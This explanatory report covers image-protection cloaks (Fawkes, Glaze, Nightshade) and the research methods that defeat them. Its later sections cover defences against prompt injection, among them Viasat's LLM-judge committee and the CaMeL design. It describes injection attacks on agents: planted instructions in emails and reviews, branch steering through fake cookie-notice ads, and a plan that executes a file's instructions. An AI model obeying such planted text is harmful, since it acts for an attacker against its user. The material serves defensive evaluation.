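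Glaze (2023) is meant to protect artists from style mimicry, in which a forger trains an existing image generator further on a few of an artist's pictures. It alters each picture so that the generator's internal representation of it resembles a different style. Nightshade is aimed at companies that train new models, which learn from its altered pictures to connect words with the wrong things. Both tools, like Fawkes, come from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago. Zhao told Michigan Public (2023) that Nightshade would not help against models already trained on an artist's work but should break future ones.

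Users had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. By 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge. These figures don't show how many pictures people cloaked. Fawkes promised "strong protection" against unauthorised face recognition. In Glaze's original evaluation, mimicry succeeded in 96% of cases with unprotected art and 6% with protected art.

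### The asymmetry of time

A cloak has to fool every model that anyone might later use on the picture, while the company that collects pictures needs only one model that the cloak doesn't fool. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes lasting protection impossible. The company can keep the old pictures and wait for a better recogniser, without having to study the cloak.

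If new recognisers had a 30% chance each year of defeating a given cloak (an invented figure), the cloak would have about a 3% chance of lasting ten years. Ten years is a reasonable period to consider, because a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them reliably at 30.

The researchers, who included Carlini and Tramèr, tested this on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person cloaked every picture of themselves the system would collect, and the system then tried to identify unaltered photographs of that person. The researchers repeated each test with 20 different people. The table shows which recognisers the cloaks fooled. CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI, which they trained further on faces.

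| Cloak | Older recognisers | MagFace (March 2021) | CLIP trained on faces (CLIP released January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Only WebFace, the model its designers had used to compute the changes | Not fooled | Not fooled |
| LowKey (January 2021) | Fooled | Fooled | 16% errors, against about 8% without a cloak |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Fooled, with 100% errors on Celeb1M, the model used to compute the changes | Not fooled | Not fooled |

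The MagFace recogniser appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, so a company using MagFace could have identified people despite the updated cloak from the day it was released. The update also did little for people who had used the first version. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%, compared with 100% when all the pictures had the new cloak.

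A company that doesn't want to wait can train against the cloak, because anyone can run the public tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked pictures of 265 people and trained a recogniser to name each person from both the altered and the unaltered pictures. An ordinary WebFace recogniser had an error rate of 55% to 77% on people with cloaks, compared with 8% on people without them. After the extra training, its error rate was no higher for people with cloaks than for the average person. Training against cloaks is much easier than adversarial training, because the cloak on a collected picture can't change as the model learns.

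They also trained a detector that found cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall. A company could use it to discard those pictures and rely on any unaltered ones. Detection itself could harm users, because the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

A separate experiment tested how quickly adversarial examples lose their effect. The researchers used PGD to alter ImageNet photographs so that four models from 2015 or earlier got every one wrong, even with five guesses per photograph. With one guess, a model from December 2015 labelled only 8% of the altered photographs correctly, while a model from October 2020 labelled 57% correctly. The newer model labelled 83% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so the old attack still reduced its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Adversarial examples apparently weaken over time but do not become harmless, and a cloak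 may keep some of its effect for years.

The tests were in some ways easier for the company than real use would be, because the pictures came from a curated collection and only one person at a time used a cloak. Other conditions favoured the cloak. The recogniser succeeded only if it ranked the right name first, although the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. Every collected picture of the user was also cloaked, but many people already had unaltered photographs online before Fawkes existed, and a company could use those.

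### Noisy upscaling and the artists' cloaks

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a public program that enlarges and cleans images. Glaze's designers had already tested a version that compressed the picture before enlarging it, and Glaze withstood it. But the enlarging program magnifies the flaws that compression leaves, whereas it was trained to handle random noise. Replacing compression with noise removed much of the protection.

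Hönig's team also used DiffPure, the purification method that proved much less robust than claimed as a defense for classifiers once attackers adapted to it. Removing cloaks is an easier task because the cloak's designers can't adapt an already published picture to DiffPure.

The study covered five historical and five contemporary artists. For each, the researchers trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures and made new images from ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse". Five paid online workers compared each image with one from a generator trained on the artist's unprotected work, judging separately which looked better and which came closer to the artist's style. The score is how often they chose the image from the generator trained on protected pictures. A score near 0% means the cloak worked, and 50% means it made no difference the workers could see.

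The score for Glaze was 30% even when no one tried to remove the protection. The figures from Glaze's original evaluation imply at most 10%, because an imitation from protected art should win only if it succeeds (6% of cases) or the imitation from unprotected art fails (4%). Hönig and colleagues think the gap probably comes from small differences in the training program, which artists can't control because the forger chooses it. With noisy upscaling, the median score was above 40% for each of the three tools. The method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

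These scores are still below 50%, so the imitations were slightly worse than those made from unprotected art. The score passed 50% when the researchers took the best result from four removal methods for each prompt, but they compared it with a single attempt made from unprotected art. A forger with unprotected art could also make four attempts and keep the best.

The workers were not artists, and most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people are the potential buyers, so an imitation that satisfies them can hurt an artist's business. Protection also varied widely between artists. It seemed strongest for artists whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures, so some of the apparent protection did not come from the cloak.

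### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public availability of the cloaks against them. Someone who can run Nightshade can make any number of altered pictures and compare them with the originals. LightShed trains a network on such pictures to reproduce the pattern that the cloak added. Given a new picture x, the network estimates the added pattern δ̂. If it finds one, LightShed subtracts it:

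x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones. It also worked on Glaze, and a single trained network could recognise several kinds of cloak. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the changes are regular. Existing cloaks use only a small part of the possible patterns, so a network can learn to recognise them.

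Nightshade can still serve its purpose when a company detects it. If the company throws away every picture it flags, the artist's work stays out of the model, which is what many artists want. Removing the alteration is worse for artists because the company can then train on the picture as if nobody had altered it. A company with billions of other pictures may not bother, but a forger who wants one artist's style has a strong reason to remove it from that artist's work.

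### What the tool makers reply

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) of the Glaze team objected that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect for artists whose styles the generator had not already learned well. They also objected that its evaluation used poor measures and that it spoiled imitations made from unprotected pictures. Partly in response to the first two objections, Hönig's study included contemporary artists and human judges.

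Hönig's team warned the Glaze Project before publishing its attack. The project accepted that the team's code produced better images than the project's own version of the attack, and released Glaze 2.1, which it says gives stronger protection than earlier versions. It added that the attack's effect varies considerably between artists and tends to be greatest on pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, and on styles such as anime that generators can already reproduce well. An update can help protect pictures an artist has not yet published, but those already online keep their old protection.

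LightShed's designers hope that attacks and cloaks will improve together. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject this idea for faces, because a company can apply each new method to the pictures it already has and ignore later pictures. The argument is somewhat weaker for art. Old photographs of a face remain useful for years because faces change slowly, but an artist may develop a new style that no earlier picture shows. The argument still applies to artists whose style stays the same.

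### Does a cloak raise the attacker's cost?

A cloak could be worth using even if a determined opponent can remove it, as long as removal takes enough time or money. The 2023 paper on PhotoGuard, a cloak against AI photo editing, states this aim in its title, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective changes to images, argues that the field should stop promising complete prevention and measure how much time or money a cloak forces an opponent to spend.

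In the tests so far, making a recogniser resist cloaks took little extra computation. To resist Fawkes and LowKey, Radiya-Dixit's team trained one for only 500 steps of 32 pictures each, although they started from a model that Fawkes's designers had already made more robust. A company can also keep its most accurate recogniser and run a more robust one only when the first is unsure. In the team's tests, fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs needed both recognisers, and overall accuracy did not fall.

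Artists' cloaks have become easier to remove as general image models have improved. LightShed needs pairs of original and altered pictures and a specially trained network, and its code is available only to researchers who ask for it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can defeat protection schemes without such training. In its tests, this approach did better than INSIGHT, a specialised removal method.

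Cloaking pictures can be a greater burden for an artist than removing the cloaks is for a forger. Cloaking makes a picture look slightly worse and takes computing power. The Glaze team uses research grants to pay for that computing in its web service, which serves artists without a suitable computer. An artist with 500 pictures online has to cloak all of them, since unprotected ones help a forger, but the forger needs to clean perhaps 18. If cloaking and cleaning each took a minute per picture (an invented figure), the artist would spend more than eight hours and the forger 18 minutes.

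A cloak still gives some protection against a forger who doesn't try to remove it. Glaze's 30% score in that case is well below 50%, so many of the imitations were visibly worse. That is a reasonable benefit for an artist who would have posted the picture anyway. But a cloak does harm if it persuades people to post work or photographs they would otherwise have kept private, a danger that both Radiya-Dixit's and Hönig's teams stress. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive face recognition, because no cloak can provide lasting protection.

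### Tests on other companies' services

Few cloaks have been tested against the commercial services they are supposed to defeat. Zhang and colleagues list 34 methods meant to stop existing generators from editing or imitating a picture. Eighteen were tested against at least one deliberate attempt to remove or bypass them, and their protection did not always hold. Only two, DORMANT and IDProtector, were tested on generators run by other companies. The results of a third, AIR, were scored with Amazon's face-recognition service.

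The survey lists 48 methods meant to stop models from learning from pictures and marks only three as having an external evaluation. Glaze is one of the three and Nightshade is not, but "external" can mean either a study with human judges or a test on a commercial service. The survey doesn't grade Fawkes and LowKey this way, but it notes that another face cloak, SocialGuard, succeeded against commercial recognition services.

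DORMANT tested its cloak on six commercial services that animate photographs of people. These tests are better evidence than tests on the researchers' own models, but they cover only the versions the companies were running at the time. None of the 34 methods has evidence from sustained use, which would show how long a published picture stays protected as the services change.

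## Where has robustness research worked in products, and how should a claim be tested?

Google's Gmail uses a defence against misspelled spam, and Viasat, a satellite-communications company, protects a ranking system with a committee of language models. Both companies report fewer successful attacks and little or no added delay. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a third example of robustness research working in a product, and they now add about 1% to computation.

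### Misspelled spam in Gmail

Spammers swap letters for lookalikes, insert invisible characters and stuff messages with harmless keywords, according to Google (2023). A filter that has learned "prize" may not recognise "pr1ze". Many text models split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelled word breaks into pieces that have little in common with the original.

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced this vocabulary with an encoder that reads characters. The encoder writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits and reads up to 16 characters per word, so each word becomes 384 numbers. A small network then compresses these to 256. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, using 16 misspelled and four correct copies of each word, so that they would produce similar outputs. A spam filter that uses the encoder should therefore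 receive nearly the same numbers for "prize" and "pr1ze".

Google says that in Gmail, the RETVec encoder improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of machine-learning chips by 83%. The 38% is a share of the spam the old model had missed. Bursztein and colleagues report that RETVec caught about 0.51 percentage points more spam at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.80%, so the old model must have missed about 1.34% of spam and the new one about 0.83%. Because this test held false positives constant, the 19.4% reduction must come from a different comparison. Google measured these results itself, on its own email.

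RETVec is only moderately robust in the laboratory. On a news-classification test, three character-altering attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% when the same model used SentencePiece, the encoder RETVec replaced in the email test. But the model was also more accurate on unaltered news with RETVec (93.7% against 89.8%), and the spam model took 30% less time to answer. A defence that saves money and improves ordinary accuracy is worth having even if it stops only some attacks. RETVec probably does little against keyword stuffing, because the added words are spelled correctly.

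### A committee of judges at Viasat

Some products use a language model as a judge to score or rank text. Viasat's judge ranks recommendations and reads user reviews, so a reviewer could plant an instruction to rank something first. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes a committee of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 that decides each ranking by majority vote. The company also added a filter to block injected instructions in reviews.

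In Viasat's internal tests, the attack success rate fell by 42 percentage points, and the delay rose by at most 15% compared with a single model. The three models can run at the same time, which keeps the delay small, but the company has to pay for three answers instead of one. The 42-point fall doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. The rate could have fallen from 90% to 48% or from 45% to 3%, and only the second would leave a system that is hard to attack.

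Voting helps only if most of the judges usually resist the attack. If an attack fools each of three judges independently with probability p, it fools the majority with probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.2, this is 10.4%, so voting roughly halves the attacker's chance. For p = 0.738, it is 83%, so voting makes the system easier to fool. The 73.8% is the success rate of Maloyan's attack against a small model, Gemma-3-4B, in benchmark tests. A committee of seven models reduced it to 19.3%, which Maloyan attributes to different models failing on different attacks. But a majority vote of seven judges all as weak as Gemma could not have reached 19.3%, however their errors were distributed, so some of the improvement must have come from adding judges that were harder to fool. A company should therefore compare a committee with its best single member rather than its worst.

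Maloyan concludes that a defence's benchmark figures don't apply to another setting without recalibration. The fall was 54.5 points on the benchmark and 42 at Viasat, but the two committees differed in both members and data, so we can't tell how much any one difference contributed to the gap.

Gmail's encoder and Viasat's committee both do a narrow job, and each company measured the result on its own data against a single earlier system. Google has better evidence that the threat is real, because spammers were already using the tricks that the encoder resists, while Viasat's testers generated the attacks themselves. Cylance's malware detector also had a narrow job and still failed, so a narrow job is not enough for success. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, so a few good cases can't show how often robustness research works in products.

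### How CaMeL limits a misled model

The encoder and the committee are meant to stop attackers from fooling a model. Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, designed CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), introduced in 2025, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes succeed. It limits what the model can do when that happens. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

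Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Ana the document she asked for in her last email." A typical agent reads the email before deciding what to do next, so an instruction planted in the email can change what it does. In CaMeL, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the document's name, fetches the document and sends it to Ana. A second, quarantined model reads the email and supplies the name, but it can't call tools or send instructions back to the planner. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

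If the email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger, the assistant won't, because the program has no such step. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the name of the payroll file. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags to decide whether to allow it. The interpreter won't send Ana the payroll file if she isn't allowed to read it, but if she is, the assistant sends her the wrong document.

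Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish between protecting a program's control flow and protecting its data flow. Separating the models guarantees that an attacker can't change the control flow, meaning which calls the program contains, their order and the conditions for running them. Unlike a detector's success rate, this guarantee doesn't weaken as an attacker makes more attempts. Protecting the data flow, meaning the values that go into those calls and conditions, depends on people writing correct policies.

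*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), written by employees of a security company, describes other limits. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it gives no protection if a scammer persuades the user to paste in a harmful one. It also doesn't check the final answer, so a summary of a malicious document could repeat the attacker's instruction to a person who might then follow it. Information can also leak indirectly. If a secret number determines how many times a program fetches a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

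### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks. Later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a rival, reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but lost most of its usefulness. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent built on the model MiMo-v2.5. Researchers with competing designs have little reason to tune CaMeL well, but both papers found that it lost usefulness when it blocked attacks.

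Part of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has returned anything, so it needs to know the output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in its two benchmarks didn't specify this format. The researchers added it, which they consider a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

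Documentation can't help when the untrusted text has to determine the action. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" can't become a fixed program until someone has read the list. In the *LLMbda Calculus* tests, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, and with the policies off, this let an attacker's instructions through. Debenedetti and colleagues had placed a similar case, a payment directed by a document, outside CaMeL's threat model.

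Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder still to plan for. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with branches for everything the screen might show. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. They say the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but they counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed 31 of the 109 tasks in that comparison, or 28%.

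The branches also made a new attack possible, which the researchers call branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it and open the attacker's site. The program still runs as written, so the control-flow guarantee holds. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but versions of the attack got past both checks.

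*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. The attacker saw only whether its injections worked and had six rounds to improve them. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. The table shows results for four of the other defences on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
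|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Two other defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points. Progent still let 7.7% of adaptive attacks through on GPT-4o-mini. Ma also led the design of ROPE, so its results need an independent check. These newer results suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit of restricting an agent with a smaller drop in completed tasks than CaMeL causes, though with weaker protection.

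The user's wording also affected how often the attack worked. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 43.3% when the request specified everything. An assistant that asks users for precise instructions may therefore be safer, but it saves them less work.

### A test procedure

A test should begin with a written threat model based on records of past abuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, provides a common vocabulary for this. It covers the stage of an attack, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and possible defences, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). For a spam filter, the threat model might describe an attacker who wants to deliver an advertisement,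 can send thousands of messages, and can check whether they reach an account the attacker controls. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the inputs that the product allowed, to find attacks missing from the records. A new product has no such records, so its developers may have to start with those of a similar one.

The evaluator then attacks the defence adaptively, using knowledge of how it works. Ma and colleagues trace this rule to work on image models, including a 2019 guide to evaluating robustness by Carlini and others. People who didn't design the defence should run the attack, because its designers may miss the same weaknesses in testing that they missed in design. The evaluator must also run the same attacks with the defence switched off. In the AutoDojo tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence would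 have seemed to work almost perfectly.

The main test should cover the whole product, including its other filters, its limits on attempts and the software that acts on the model's answer. It should count harmful outcomes, such as a stolen file, rather than wrong labels. Switching off one component at a time then shows which ones provide the protection, as it did for CaMeL's policies.

Detection rates should be measured at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the detector's threshold on harmless traffic from the product, for example so that it flags one input in 1,000, and then measures how many attacks it catches. Confirming a false-positive rate that low takes a large sample. If the detector flags none of 3,000 harmless inputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. CaMeL has no threshold to set, so the equivalent figure is the share of ordinary tasks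 it completes.

The report should also state how many attempts, how much money and how many hours of skilled work it takes to break the defence. A single success rate doesn't show this, so the evaluator should give the rate after one, ten, a hundred and a thousand attempts. The report should also include the defence's running cost, the delay it adds and its effect on usefulness. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 papers, 19.6% of those it classified, reported security, delay, usefulness and cost together. For one defence, IPIGuard, it lists an attack success rate below 1%, 14,605 tokens and 13.88 seconds per task, and 67.7% of ordinary tasks completed. A company could use those figures to estimate the cost of running the defence, but not how much an attacker would have to spend.

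Finally, the evaluator repeats the test after every change to the model, the threshold or the tools the model can use, and when stronger attacking models appear. Maloyan's procedure for deploying defences likewise ends with monitoring and regular retesting. Old attacks can show whether an update has reopened a known weakness, but each round also needs a new adaptive search.

### "99% of attacks blocked"

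Suppose a company sells a detector for email assistants and advertises "99% of attacks blocked". It tried 1,000 prompt injections, and ten succeeded. The claim could be true with any of the invented answers in this table.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the attacks come from? | Abuse records and a random sample of allowed emails | A public list that is two years old |
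| How many succeed without the detector? | 600 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Did anyone adapt attacks to this detector? | Outside testers who knew its design | Nobody |
| What does "blocked" mean? | The assistant did nothing harmful | The detector raised an alarm |
| How many harmless emails does it flag? | One in 10,000 of customers' emails | The company didn't measure this |
| What does it take to break? | Two weeks of an expert's time | Forty automated attempts costing $5 |
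| Which version did the company test? | The one on sale | One with an older language model |

The answer to the second question alone can change what the claim means. If 600 attacks succeed without the detector and ten with it, the detector prevents 98% of the successes. If only 30 succeed without it and ten with it, the assistant already resists 97% of the attacks, and the detector prevents two-thirds of the rest.

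The average can also hide a trick that works well. If all ten successes used the same trick, which appeared 20 times on the list, that trick works half the time. An attacker who discovers this will stop using the others, and the detector will then block about 50% of their attacks.

A more useful claim might be: "In September 2026, three outside testers who knew the design attacked the current version of the whole assistant, with up to 500 attempts per scenario. They made it send private data to a stranger in 4% of scenarios, at a median cost of $300 per success. At the same settings, its detector flagged one in 10,000 of customers' harmless emails." A buyer could compare the $300 with what the data would be worth to a thief, and work out how many harmless emails the detector would flag each day.
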